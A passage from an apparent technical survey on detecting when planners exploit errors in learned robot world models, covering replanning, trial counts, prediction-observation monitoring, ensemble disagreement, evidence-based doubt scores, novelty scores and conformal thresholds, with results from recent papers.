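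In the ball-in-a-cup task, the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model did predict these collisions when Lutter and colleagues ran it on action sequences without searching. Only the planner found sequences for which the model missed the collision, so spot checks on ordinary sequences could have suggested that the model was accurate here.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) instead starts with action sequences verified to fail, and defines value optimism as the share of them that the model values above 0.5. This measures how often a model mistakes failures for successes even when no planner has searched for its errors. A model that gives similarly low values to actions that succeed and actions that fail is not optimistic, but it is still insensitive to failure.

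Spieler and Behnke (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Dream-MPC*. They found quite small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, using three training seeds and ten test episodes for each. They suggest the differences were small because the agent predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

The amount of search may also matter. The version of Dream-MPC that Spieler and Behnke built on Dreamer, an earlier world-model agent, improves five action sequences with one gradient step each, whereas CEM on Wall tries 9,000. The acrobot also has only one control, so there are few ways to combine actions. In the paper's tests, this version scored an average of 147 out of 1,000 on the acrobot task, so it probably made few very high predictions that could be wrong. Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that their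 models of other environments may be less accurate.

### What replanning repairs and what it hides

Most published success rates come from agents that replan. In model predictive control (MPC), an agent executes the beginning of a plan, observes the result and searches again from there. DINO-WM's success rate on Wall is 0.88 with MPC, and a reader could not tell from that figure that the adversarial rate is 52%. The standard protocol stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans begin to get worse, and agents whose first plan fails get a second one. The success rate of the first plans alone is 0.54. On Cube, replanning raises the success rate only from 0.64, the rate for the final plans of a full search, to 0.70.

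Replanning works best when a new observation removes the error. For example, an agent that has drifted slightly left begins its next search from its real position. But if the agent faces a solid wall and the model still predicts that it can walk through, the new search will return the same bad plan. The agent may keep trying until time runs out.

Boney and colleagues argue that replanning can even make exploitation worse. Each search usually starts from the previous solution, so the planner in effect keeps optimizing the same plan for many more iterations. In their half-cheetah experiment with replanning, the gradient-based planner failed completely unless they penalized unfamiliar trajectories.

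Making an agent replan less often can show how much it relies on replanning. When Lutter and colleagues did this, the effect depended on the model. On the ball-and-cup task and a walking task, agents with ensembles of deterministic models lost no reward, while agents with ensembles of stochastic models lost a lot. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports a related test in which the agent kept replanning, but from predicted states instead of new observations. On near variants of familiar tasks, its success rate stayed above 90% for up to ten control steps without an observation, but it failed after 25.

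### How many trials one plan needs

In a deterministic environment, one execution shows whether a plan works from a given start. In a stochastic one, even a sound plan sometimes fails, so the right comparison for trial results is the plan's success rate when replayed in the model, not the score it had when the planner sampled it. The plan through the hatch succeeds in only one replay in ten, so a failed trial is no evidence of a model error.

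Suppose a plan succeeds in 90% of replays. If the model is right, a single trial fails with probability 0.1, so one failure is hardly decisive evidence against the model. Two failures in two trials have a probability of 0.01, and four or more failures in ten trials have a probability of about 0.013.

It takes more successes to confirm a high success rate than failures to refute it. A plan with failure rate *f* passes all of *n* independent trials with probability (1−*f*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is about 10% after 30 trials without a failure and about 1% after 300. The same rule applies to the zeros in the table of adversarial rates. CEM with DINO-WM lost none of the 46 PushT problems it solved, which is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about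 6%.

Telling an artifact from a real opportunity usually takes far fewer trials, because their success rates differ so much. The earlier example had one real plan for every four artifacts. If real plans succeed 90% of the time and artifacts 5%, one success multiplies the odds that the plan is real by 0.9/0.05 = 18, compared with 4.5 for the detector in that example. This raises the probability that the plan is real from 20% to 82%, and a second success raises it to about 99%.

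An agent can also decide after each trial whether to continue. A sequential probability ratio test does this by comparing two hypotheses, for instance that the plan succeeds 90% of the time or 50% of the time. Each failure multiplies the odds in favor of the 50% hypothesis by 5, and each success multiplies the odds in favor of the 90% hypothesis by 1.8. If the agent starts at even odds and stops once they reach 20 to 1 either way, it rejects the plan when the first two trials fail and accepts it when the first six succeed. Under either hypothesis, the chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%.

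Testing many plans reintroduces selection bias. If an agent tries 40 artifacts once each and each has a 5% chance of success, about two will succeed. The agent should retest those that succeed and estimate their success rates from the new trials alone.

A trial can fail even when the model is right about the surroundings. In the systems that *Plans Are Not Executions* (2026) considers, a planner proposes a trajectory and a separate controller turns it into motion. If that controller behaves differently from the one in the training data, the agent won't follow the path the model assumed. One can check for this by recording the agent's actual motion and feeding it to a world model that accepts such motion as input. If the model now predicts the failure, the problem is probably in the controller.

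### Stopping when the observations leave the predicted path

An agent needn't finish a plan to learn that it is failing. The plan includes a prediction for every step, so the agent can compare each predicted state with what it observes. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, measure the distance between the two and make the agent replan when it exceeds a threshold

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0\,\exp(-\alpha_\delta\,\bar d)\,\exp(-\alpha_L\,\bar L)$$

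where ε₀ is the basic tolerance, *d̄* is the recent average distance, *L̄* is a recent estimate of how much the state changes per unit of action, and the two α's are weights. The threshold therefore becomes stricter when the plan has been drifting or when small movements have large effects. When a robot arm opens a door, for instance, a small movement near the hinge changes the door's angle a lot.

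In 50 trials on a real Franka arm, this method succeeded 36 times, compared with 34 for replanning at every step, and it queried the model over 80% less often. The two extra successes could easily be chance, so the trials show only that the method saves computation. Cheng and colleagues also found that blurred or noisy images triggered unnecessary replanning even when the state predictions were perfect.

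In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a large visual difference may be harmless, while a slight change in an object's position can ruin the next action. They work with world action models, which predict images and actions together, and train a second network to predict whether the remaining actions will still work. Its inputs are the latest camera image, the predicted images, the remaining actions and the instruction. Its training examples include successful runs, failed runs and successful sequences that they corrupted, for instance by reversing the gripper commands.

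On 50 simulated tasks, robots with this trained check succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 87.5% for robots that executed 64 actions at a time without any check. The gain was only 1.4 percentage points, and 0.8 when the scenes were randomized. Wang and colleagues report a larger gain over the unchecked robot, 13.33%, on six tasks with a real two-armed robot. In simulation, two simpler checks did slightly worse than no check. Robots that compared predicted and observed images succeeded 86.7% of the time, and those that compared latent states succeeded 85.8% of the time.

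Some systems check more specific expectations. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), an agent lists conditions that should hold after each skill in a plan. If, for example, two glued blocks should rise together but separate, the agent stops and can revise the plan, run an experiment or edit its simulator. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) monitors estimated progress on the task. The robot always executes a short first part of its plan, then continues only while the next few actions are likely to advance the task.

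When a vision-language model interprets camera images, its output can change drastically from one image to the next, so a planner that replans at every mismatch may never stop replanning. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) therefore counts contradictions as evidence against the whole plan only if they are persistent and high-confidence. A separate rule can interrupt the plan before an unsafe action.

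Failure thresholds can be set using only successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a model that learns only from successful demonstrations and predicts the end state of each short stretch of movement. Conformal prediction then uses a small set of successful runs to set the largest acceptable mismatch, so that new successful runs exceed it no more often than a chosen rate. In tests on four surgery-like tasks with twenty kinds of failure, some on a real surgical research robot, this monitor caught more failures than the methods it was compared with and raised few false alarms.

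The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the new runs resemble the calibration runs, as *Foresight* (2026) notes about its own monitor for long manipulation tasks. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reports violating the formal assumption, although its threshold still worked well on a real two-armed robot. A planner that searches for unusually high returns will probably produce plans that differ from the calibration runs, so the stated false-alarm rate may not apply to them. Comparing predictions with observations still has an advantage over measuring novelty. If the gap behind the cupboard is real and the model predicts the passage correctly, the prediction will match the observation, however unfamiliar the place is.

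Monitoring can also detect a failure too late. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) records a Pacman game in which a ghost caught the agent at action 17, with seven predicted states remaining. Similarly, an agent heading for a solid wall may see exactly what the model predicted until it touches the wall.

### When a trial is costly or irreversible

The value of a trial depends on how often the agent could use the result. In the two rooms, a real gap would save 7 steps compared with the door. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the gap is real. For a single trip, the expected saving is 1.4 steps, so going to look is worthwhile only if a failed attempt adds fewer than 1.75 steps. If the agent expects to make the same trip at least five times, the trial saves steps on average even when a failed attempt uses up the whole episode, which takes 8 steps more than the door.

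The agent can limit the harm from a failed plan by carrying out the reversible part first and checking its position before continuing. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends checking sooner when an action is irreversible, involves contact or has a very uncertain outcome. The agent can also test the doubtful step separately, at low speed or with a cheap object in place of a fragile one. The result applies to the full plan only if the change in speed or object doesn't affect the outcome of that step.

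Some failures are too serious to risk even once. Boney and colleagues could let their reactor exceed its pressure limit because it was simulated, but nobody should test the model by trying the same plan on a real plant. Repeated success in safer conditions may not be enough, since 300 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%. For plans like these, the agent has to rely mainly on evidence it can get without carrying them out.

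## Experiments on uncertainty estimates as detectors

An agent can compute ensemble disagreement for every plan it considers, using recordings it already has and without executing the plan. But disagreement works as a detector only if it rises where the model's predictions are wrong, so researchers compare it with the errors they measure by replaying the same actions in a simulator.

### Computing disagreement for one step

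In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) freeze a trained world model and add an ensemble of five small networks (ten in their simplest task) that learn to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Each predicts a normal distribution whose mean is the expected next state and whose variance is how much the next state varies by chance.

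The variance lets them separate chance from epistemic uncertainty. They pool the five distributions, measure the entropy of the pool (how spread out it is), and subtract the average entropy of the members. If all five predict the same wide distribution, the result is zero. When the latent state is a single number and all *K* members predict the same variance σ², their measure simplifies to

$$D=-\ln\Big[\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\Big(-\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{4\sigma^2}\Big)\Big]$$

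where μᵢ is the mean that member *i* predicts.

Suppose the step leads into the solid wall behind the cupboard, where there are no recordings, and σ is 1. Three members predict that the agent stops at the wall, and two predict that it ends up three units further on. Of the 25 pairs in the sum, 13 agree fully and contribute 1 each, while the other 12 contribute exp(−9/4), or about 0.105, each, so *D* is about 0.56. If every member predicted much more random variation, with σ = 3, *D* would be only about 0.11 for the same split.

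Ensemble members should disagree more where data are thin, because training pulls each member's predictions towards the recorded outcomes. Near the recordings, their predictions end up similar whatever weights they started from. There are no recorded outcomes behind the cupboard, so each prediction there depends on the network's starting weights and how it happens to extrapolate.

To score a whole plan, one can run its actions through the world model, compute *D* at each predicted state, and add up the results. But a sum penalizes long plans. If an ordinary step has *D* = 0.05, the 12-step plan through the door totals 0.60 and the 5-step plan through the wall totals 0.76, but a sound 16-step detour would total 0.80 and look worse than both. Using the largest single value instead avoids this problem, but then one noisy estimate can cause a sound plan to be rejected.

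### Errors that every member shares

If two members predict different outcomes, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, they may both be wrong.

Every ensemble member trained on the mislabelled Wall recordings learns the same error, so adding members doesn't help. Members with the same design may also extrapolate in the same way.

A shared encoder, the network that turns images into latent states, is another source of errors that all ensemble members share. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) describe how a model given an image of an unfamiliar maze can reconstruct it with the agent and the goal in the right places but the walls of a different maze from the training data. An ensemble that works on those latent states starts from the wrong walls, so all its members could agree on a path through a passage that isn't there. In Seo and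 colleagues' design, the encoder also produces the targets that the members learn to predict, so those targets contain its mistakes.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty, and that low disagreement doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. They keep it separate for practical reasons. A world model learns its latent states and its dynamics together, so several copies of the dynamics would have to learn to predict latent states that keep changing during training, and copying a large model takes a lot of compute.

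### Disagreement can fall while the error grows

A plan's score sums the ensemble's disagreement at each step, but each step starts from the state the model predicted at the previous one. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether single-step disagreement still tracks the error after many such steps. They used Dreamer-style world models, with either continuous or discrete latent states, on four simulated control tasks: cartpole swing-up, cheetah run, hopper hop and walker run. They trained with five random seeds per task and added an ensemble of five predictors to each trained model.

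For each seed and task, they then chose ten starting states with very low disagreement and ten with very high disagreement. From each state, they ran ten 50-step predictions with the model, using a trained policy to choose the actions. An extra decoder translated the latent states into body positions. They also ran the same actions in the simulator from the same starting state and measured how far the predicted positions were from the true ones.

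Disagreement flagged the unusual starts but then fell quickly to the level of the ordinary ones, even though the position error kept growing. From ordinary starts, disagreement stayed low throughout, although the error also grew. When the model received a new observation at every step, its predictions from ordinary starts stayed accurate, and those from unusual starts improved.

Some of the fall was expected, because Berger and colleagues picked the unusual starts for their extreme disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more moderate ones. This can't explain why the measure failed to rise with the error at the ordinary starts, which they picked for low disagreement.

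They also compared rewards from 1,000 random starts per trained model. The predicted rewards were systematically higher than those the same actions earned in the simulator, whereas predictions that used each new observation were about right. The policy chose its actions in response to predicted states, so replaying them as a fixed sequence could lose reward even if the model had no bias towards high rewards. This is still the relevant comparison for a plan. They did not search for high-reward plans, but a Dreamer policy learns from the model's predictions, and this training already favours actions that the model overrates.

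Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call attractor behaviour. When a predicted state is unlike the training data, the model's next predictions drift back to states that were common in training, even if the real body is far from them. The ensemble members make similar predictions from those states, so disagreement falls. If the training data came mostly from a successful agent, the common states also have high rewards, which would raise the predicted rewards.

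In the two rooms, a model might predict that an agent at the solid wall is suddenly in the middle of the second room. At most that one step of the plan looks doubtful, because the walk from there to the goal resembles hundreds of recordings and every ensemble member predicts it correctly from the false starting point.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. It consists mainly of two-dimensional plots of the latent states that show the direction in which predictions move, using the best run for each task. Berger and colleagues call these findings observations rather than definitive results. For comparison, they also plotted an ensemble that predicts body states directly. It became unstable after an unusual start and showed high disagreement, but it modelled a different version of the cheetah. They suspect that the drift comes from how the latent-state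 models learn their latent states, in which case a better uncertainty estimate alone would not remove it. They leave a formal account to future work.

### Counting evidence for each transition

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, look for uncertainty in a different place. Their method, LucidWM, applies to world models whose latent state consists of discrete variables, such as 32 variables with 32 possible values each. For each variable, the model's transition network produces one number per value, and a standard model converts these numbers into probabilities. LucidWM instead converts them into amounts of evidence. If *S* is the total evidence and *W* a constant (usually 2), the "doubt" of the transition is

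$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}$$

Suppose a variable has three possible values, and eight recorded transitions from the same state and action led to the first value six times and to the second twice. Then *S* = 8 and the doubt is 0.2. The model spreads that 0.2 evenly over all three values, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. A transition with 198 units of evidence could have the same probabilities but a doubt of 0.01. Any score that depends only on the probabilities, such as their entropy, would be the same for both. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the standard model treats every transition as if it had 198 units of evidence, including transitions that don't appear in its training data.

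The ordinary training loss leaves the total evidence largely undetermined. LucidWM therefore adds a penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero, so that it stays high only where fitting the recorded transitions requires it. If the model had a separate table entry for each state and action, an action never tried in a given state would have a doubt of 1, even if the state and the action each appeared elsewhere in the data. A neural network shares parameters across states and actions, so experiments are needed to show whether doubt rises away from the data.

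The method then computes the trust in each step of a plan as (1−*u*)/(1−0.01), averaged over the latent variables, and the trust in a later state as the product of all the trusts before it. In an example from the paper, steps 3 and 4 of an eight-step sequence have a doubt of 0.40 and the rest are familiar. Each doubtful step has a trust of 0.61, so the trust falls to 0.37 at step 4 and stays there to the end, even though the later steps are familiar. This is a sensible response to the pattern in *Biased Dreams*, provided that the step where the prediction goes wrong registers as doubtful. If the error builds up over many steps that each look familiar, multiplying won't reveal it.

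LucidWM compares plans by multiplying each predicted reward by the trust at that point, so rewards after a doubtful step count for less. This lowers the score of a doubtful plan only if the rewards are positive. In the two rooms, every step has a reward of −1, so giving later steps less weight would make the plan through the solid wall look better. The designer would first have to redefine the task, for example with a positive reward at the goal.

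### How the evidence score compares with other scores

Wen and colleagues built their method into four world models and compared it with seventeen other scores across two tests, using eleven in each. For the first test, they trained an agent in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room and drove fixed routes through both versions of the maze. A good score should rank images from the opened room as less familiar than the rest. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over five seeds.

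| World model | LucidWM doubt | Entropy of the prediction | Disagreement of five transition networks | Disagreement of three separately trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.33 | not available |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.83 | not available |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.59 | not available |

An AUROC of 0.21 is much worse than guessing, and it means the three models agreed more closely about the new room than about the old maze. The new room had the same kind of walls as the others but in a new layout, and the models made sharp predictions there. Ensemble disagreement did well on only one of the four world models, so results from one architecture are a poor guide to another. Even on EMERALD, where ensemble disagreement reached 0.83, LucidWM did clearly better. But the test comes after the agent has seen the new room,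 and a detector for plans has to work before that.

The second test is closer to planning. The models predicted ahead from real starting states, once with the agent's own actions and once with random ones. Wen and colleagues then divided each score's average under random actions by its average under the agent's actions. LucidWM had the highest ratio in all sixteen combinations of model and task, ranging from 1.15 to 5.62. The ratio for disagreement among five transition networks was below 1 in three combinations, between 1.01 and 1.04 in six, and at least 1.33 in the other seven.

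These ratios don't measure how well a score separates good predictions from bad ones. A score that is always 10 for good predictions and 11 for bad ones has a ratio of only 1.1 but an AUROC of 1. Random actions also differ from the actions a planner would choose. The comparison changes two things at once, because LucidWM both trains the world model differently and computes the score differently. The changed training is essential, since the same formula applied to the unmodified models gave ratios near or below 1 in most combinations.

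Wen and colleagues also measured prediction error directly. The model predicted 15 steps ahead from 480 real states per run, and they removed the fifth of predicted steps with the lowest trust. Much of the reduction in error came from depth alone, because predictions get worse with every step and trust can only fall. They therefore also ranked steps only against others at the same depth. Over ten runs on four tasks, removing the least trusted fifth then cut the average error by 11.0%, compared with 6.8% when steps were ranked by the doubt of the current step and 3.6% when they were ranked by entropy. Trust therefore carries some information beyond the length of the plan, but not much.

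The paper's most striking claims rest on small case studies. The alarm went off before each of 20 consecutive falls of the simulated cheetah, typically four steps ahead, while an alarm based on entropy missed all 20. By the 3/*n* rule, 20 successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 15%, and the count doesn't measure how often the alarm goes off falsely.

The claim that acting on trust estimates shortens the path to the goal from 362 steps to 190 comes from a single pair of runs. In both, the same agent, with the same random seed, entered a dead end where the walls of the far part had been repainted. In one run, a rule turned the agent around after three doubtful images in a row. In the other, the agent circled there until step 262. The walls had not moved, so a plan through the repainted part could have been sound. The rule detected an unfamiliar scene, which happened to be a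 place where the agent's policy did badly.

A larger experiment with 50 seeds found a smaller benefit. In Crafter, an open-world survival game, the agent imagined eight futures of 15 steps each and took the first action of the best one. Weighting the rewards by trust changed its choice 43% of the time and reduced deaths by about 7%, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps (*p* = 0.041). This result bears most directly on choosing between sampled plans.

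### Signals from one model

LucidWM needs a particular kind of latent state and special training, but Hansen and Wang compute three scores from an ordinary model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 simulated tasks. The model generates each next latent state from random noise in several stages, much as a diffusion planner generates a plan. The first score is the spread of the predictions when the generation is repeated with different noise. The second is how much the prediction still changes in the later stages. For the third, they decode the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again and measure the difference between the two latent states, which is large when the prediction doesn't correspond to any image the model can represent well. All three scores rise when there is more motion in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each score by the typical amount of motion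 in the task.

On 9,000 held-out recordings of 24 frames each, all three had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with the quality of the predicted images. This may not contradict *Biased Dreams*, because a score can rank recordings well without tracking how the error grows within any one of them. The recordings also come from 200 very different tasks, so part of the correlation may reflect which tasks are hard for the model, which wouldn't help an agent choose between plans for one task. Berger and colleagues also predicted about twice as many steps ahead, with a different kind of model.

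The spread over noise is also a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty, although Hansen and Wang describe it as one. A model that correctly gives the hatch a one-in-ten chance of being open will generate it open in some repetitions and closed in others.

Hansen and Wang conclude that such errors come mainly from poor data coverage. The Wall task is a counterexample, because wrong labels caused most of its bad plans. Where coverage is the problem, an agent can use the scores to decide what to try. In ten unfamiliar tasks, Hansen and Wang used the model to predict candidate trajectories, ran the ones with the highest round-trip score, and retrained on 50 trajectories per task. Planning performance rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.362 using recordings from people or expert policies and 0.228 using random actions. With three test episodes per task, small differences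 between these figures mean little.

An older method compares the model with a value function, a network that estimates the return still to come from a given state. An agent with both can estimate a plan's return by applying the value function to the starting state, or by adding up the model's predicted rewards over some number of steps and then adding the value function's estimate for the last state. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos and colleagues, 2022) treats disagreement between such estimates as a sign that the agent is in an unfamiliar state.

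Suppose the value function has learned from experience that the goal is 12 steps away, but the model predicts that the agent can go through a solid wall in three steps and end up two steps from the goal. The value function's estimate is then −12, and the estimate from the model's plan is −5. The same mismatch would occur if the wall had a real gap that the agent had never used, so it can't be used to distinguish an artifact from a real shortcut. The mismatch may also disappear if the agent trains its value function on the model's own predictions, as Dreamer does, because the value function can then learn −5 too.

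Berger and colleagues cite this method and *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) as work on latent models that relies on single-step uncertainty to indicate error over longer predictions. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* uses uncertainty to guide exploration and imagination. The results from Berger and colleagues give reason to check, for each new model, whether single-step uncertainty does indicate longer-term error.

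### Choosing a threshold

Seo and colleagues set their disagreement threshold by conformal prediction on recordings held out of training. They use it in a safety filter, which checks each action that a person or a policy proposes and replaces it if it seems to lead to failure. A state counts as a failure if it resembles recorded failures, and a step counts as one if its disagreement exceeds the threshold. A learned value function estimates whether the robot can still avoid both kinds of failure.

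The paper used 30 held-out runs to set a disagreement threshold for a robot that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. For each run, it found the level of disagreement that only a tenth of the steps exceed, and it took the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the threshold. A new run from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of staying below the threshold in at least nine tenths of its steps. The 90% figure is an average over all the sets of 30 runs that might have been collected. By the paper's formula, there is about a 4% chance that the true figure for a given set is below 80%.

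The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, because the calculation uses no examples of bad predictions, and a wrong prediction passes at any threshold if all the ensemble members agree on it. In a test with a simulated car and no training data from the danger zone, the conformal threshold classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones correctly. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%. Likelihood scores, which measure novelty instead of disagreement, gave fewer false alarms but missed 13% or 44% of unsafe states, depending on their inputs, compared with 5% for the conformal threshold.

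In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement, and 20% with the full filter. Timeouts rose from 1% to 8%. When Seo and colleagues used the spread of the members' means without allowing for chance variation, failures fell to 18%, but timeouts rose to 28%. Separating chance variation from epistemic uncertainty thus mainly prevented needless interventions.

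They also tested the filter on a real Franka arm with a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, this time with a filter in control. The tower fell in 8% of the runs with the full filter and in 82% with a version that ignored disagreement, even though they had made that version more cautious to keep the comparison fair. This is strong evidence that a filter using disagreement can prevent real failures moments before they happen. But all the recorded sequences were bad, so the replay can't measure how often the filter would block a sound one. When the robot faces a tower with a completely different arrangement of blocks, the system halts, whether or not the move would have worked.

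## Experiments on novelty and density scores

Ensemble disagreement detects unfamiliar situations only indirectly, through differences between networks trained on the same recordings. A novelty score compares the plan with the recordings directly, so it doesn't rely on the networks extrapolating differently. What it can detect depends on how much of the plan it compares at a time.

### Familiar states joined by an impossible step

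Suppose every spot on the floor of both rooms lies within 0.2 units of a recorded position. In a sampled plan, the agent walks up to the solid wall, far from the door. In one step it moves from 0.5 units on the near side of the wall to 0.5 units on the far side, then walks to the goal.

A *state score* measures how much each predicted state differs from the data. It never exceeds 0.2 for this plan, because people often stood on both sides of the wall.

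A *transition score* compares pairs of consecutive states. No recorded step here crosses the wall, so both positions in every recorded pair are on the same side. At least one of them is therefore 0.5 units or more from its counterpart in the planned step, which makes the planned step stand out. A shorter step might not stand out, because a crossing from 0.05 units on one side of the wall to 0.05 units on the other could be within 0.05 units of a recorded pair.

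A *trajectory score* compares the whole plan with whole recordings. It would flag the plan through the wall, but it would also flag a sound plan that joins familiar parts in a new way, such as a walk from a far corner to the door followed by a walk from the door to the goal, if no single recording contains both. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) gives an example in which a planner joined nine generated segments into one plan for a simulated four-legged robot in a giant maze. No recorded trajectory was that long, so the plan as a whole was new. Most of it was valid, but the second segment passed through walls. A single score for the whole plan can't distinguish that segment from the other eight.

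### From distance to density

A single stray recording can make an odd state look normal when novelty is measured by nearest-neighbour distance, so researchers often average the distances to several neighbours. *ATLAS* (2026), which proposes a method for more reliable planning with world models, uses the 50 nearest of 50,000 training states. It first rescales each coordinate by its spread in the data so that the result doesn't depend on the units. Distances between latent states are harder to interpret, because the encoder may produce almost identical latent states for two images that differ only in whether the hatch is open.

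A density score also takes into account how many recordings lie nearby. One can place a small bell curve of width σ on each of the *N* recordings *x*ᵢ and average them to get a density *p*. Then

$$-\sigma^2\log p(x)\;=\;-\sigma^2\log\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\Big]+\text{constant}$$

If one recording is much closer than the rest, the score is half the squared distance to it plus a constant. Ten recordings at that distance instead of one would lower the score by about 2.3σ². *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) treats the score as a smoothed distance to the data and penalizes plans by the score of each state-action pair. A pair can be close to the data even when the predicted next state is wrong, so this penalty doesn't replace a transition score.

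The gradient of log *p* is called the score field. At each point it points towards denser data, and at a distance *r* from a lone recording its length is *r*/σ². A network can learn the score field from examples without computing the density, which helps when a latent state has thousands of numbers.

### Penalizing unfamiliar states during planning

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a state score to DINO-WM's planner. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on the latent states of the recorded images. Such a network should rebuild familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the novelty score. The cost of a plan becomes

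$$L = L_{\text{goal}} + w\sum_i L_{\text{rec}}(z_i)$$

where *L*_goal is the distance from the final predicted state to the goal, *L*_rec(*z*ᵢ) is the reconstruction error of the *i*-th predicted state, and *w* sets the weight of the penalty. CEM then searches for plans with a low total cost.

They tested it on a simulated robot arm that pushes small particles, pushes a rope, or grabs and places a cloth. To study an imperfect model, they trained it on only 100 random sequences of 20 frames for the particles, 1,000 of 20 frames for the rope and 100 of 5 frames for the cloth. They scored each plan by the Chamfer distance, which measures how far the particles in the final scene are from the nearest ones in the goal scene and vice versa. The table shows how much each penalty weight changed the average distance compared with no penalty, so negative figures are improvements.

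| Penalty weight *w* | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

The paper's headline results use the best weight for each task. They probably overstate performance somewhat, because each is the best of four results and each result averages only five scenes. The cloth column fluctuates, which suggests a lot of noise. Still, the penalty helped in eleven of the twelve settings. Jing and Boularias suspect that a heavy penalty outweighs the goal, which would explain why the largest weight was never the best.

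The distances come from executed plans, so they measure what the agent achieved, not just what the model predicted. They don't show how well the score separates artifacts from sound plans. The penalty might help by rejecting artifacts or just by keeping the arm's movements modest. In decoded images, the predictions for penalized plans were closer to what happened, which is some evidence that the penalty rejects artifacts. In the two rooms, though, it would miss the plan that goes through the wall, because both sides of the wall look familiar.

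### A score for single transitions

In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) built a transition score for the released DINO-WM models of Wall and of PointMaze, in which the agent moves through a maze. They took real transitions from about 500 trajectories and added random noise to the next state in each. Given the clean current state and the noisy next state, a network learned which way and how far the noise had moved the next state. Training used no world-model predictions or error labels.

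The network takes a world model's prediction and outputs a vector pointing from the predicted state towards the states that could really follow the current one. The detector's score is the squared length of this vector. For the step through the solid wall, the vector should point from the far side back to the near side, where every real step from the agent's current position ends. If the agent is already in the second room, the same predicted state should get only a short vector. Running the network once takes about half as much computation as one prediction by the world model.

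Alrasheed and colleagues tested the detector by comparing the world model's predictions with the real next states and labeling predictions with above-median error as incorrect. The detector's AUROC was 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a baseline that fits a single Gaussian to valid states. They conclude that a detector has to model several possible outcomes at once. But the baseline as they describe it also ignores the current state, so the improvement may come partly from judging transitions instead of states.

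Splitting at the median labels half of the predictions "incorrect" however good the model is, and an error just above the median may be harmless to a plan. The AUROC held steady under stricter and more lenient definitions of an error, so the result doesn't depend on splitting at the median. Using more than a few hundred training trajectories didn't improve the AUROC.

These AUROCs would still mean many false alarms. If the scores in each half were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector that caught 80% of the worse half would also flag 36% of the better half on Wall and 56% on PointMaze. If it flagged predictions independently, a plan of five predictions from the better half on Wall would go unflagged only about one time in ten.

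The score does better at finding errors within an image. A latent state in DINO-WM is a grid of 196 patches, and the arrow has a part for each patch. Alrasheed and colleagues measured how well the lengths of these parts rank the wrong patches above the right ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Guessing gives 0.50. The network reached 0.71 on Wall and 0.87 on PointMaze, where the agent occupies only a small part of the scene. The PointMaze figure barely changed as predictions ran further ahead, although the total error more than doubled. The test has no baseline method. Alrasheed and colleagues reason that a single bell curve can't locate errors, but one fitted separately to each coordinate of the latent state would also give a score per patch.

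They also tried to correct predictions by moving them a short way along the arrow. One step improved almost every prediction but reduced the average error by only 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. They did not test whether the corrected predictions lead to better plans.

The correction is weak because the arrow points only towards the set of valid next states. If the model predicts a position slightly left of the agent's true next position on open floor, both positions are valid and the arrow is short. Near the door, such an error could decide whether the agent gets through or hits the frame. The fault in the Wall data may well cause such errors, since a predicted move half as long as the real one is what a smaller action would produce. Knowing the action ought to help, but a variant of the detector that inferred the action from the two states did no better than guessing.

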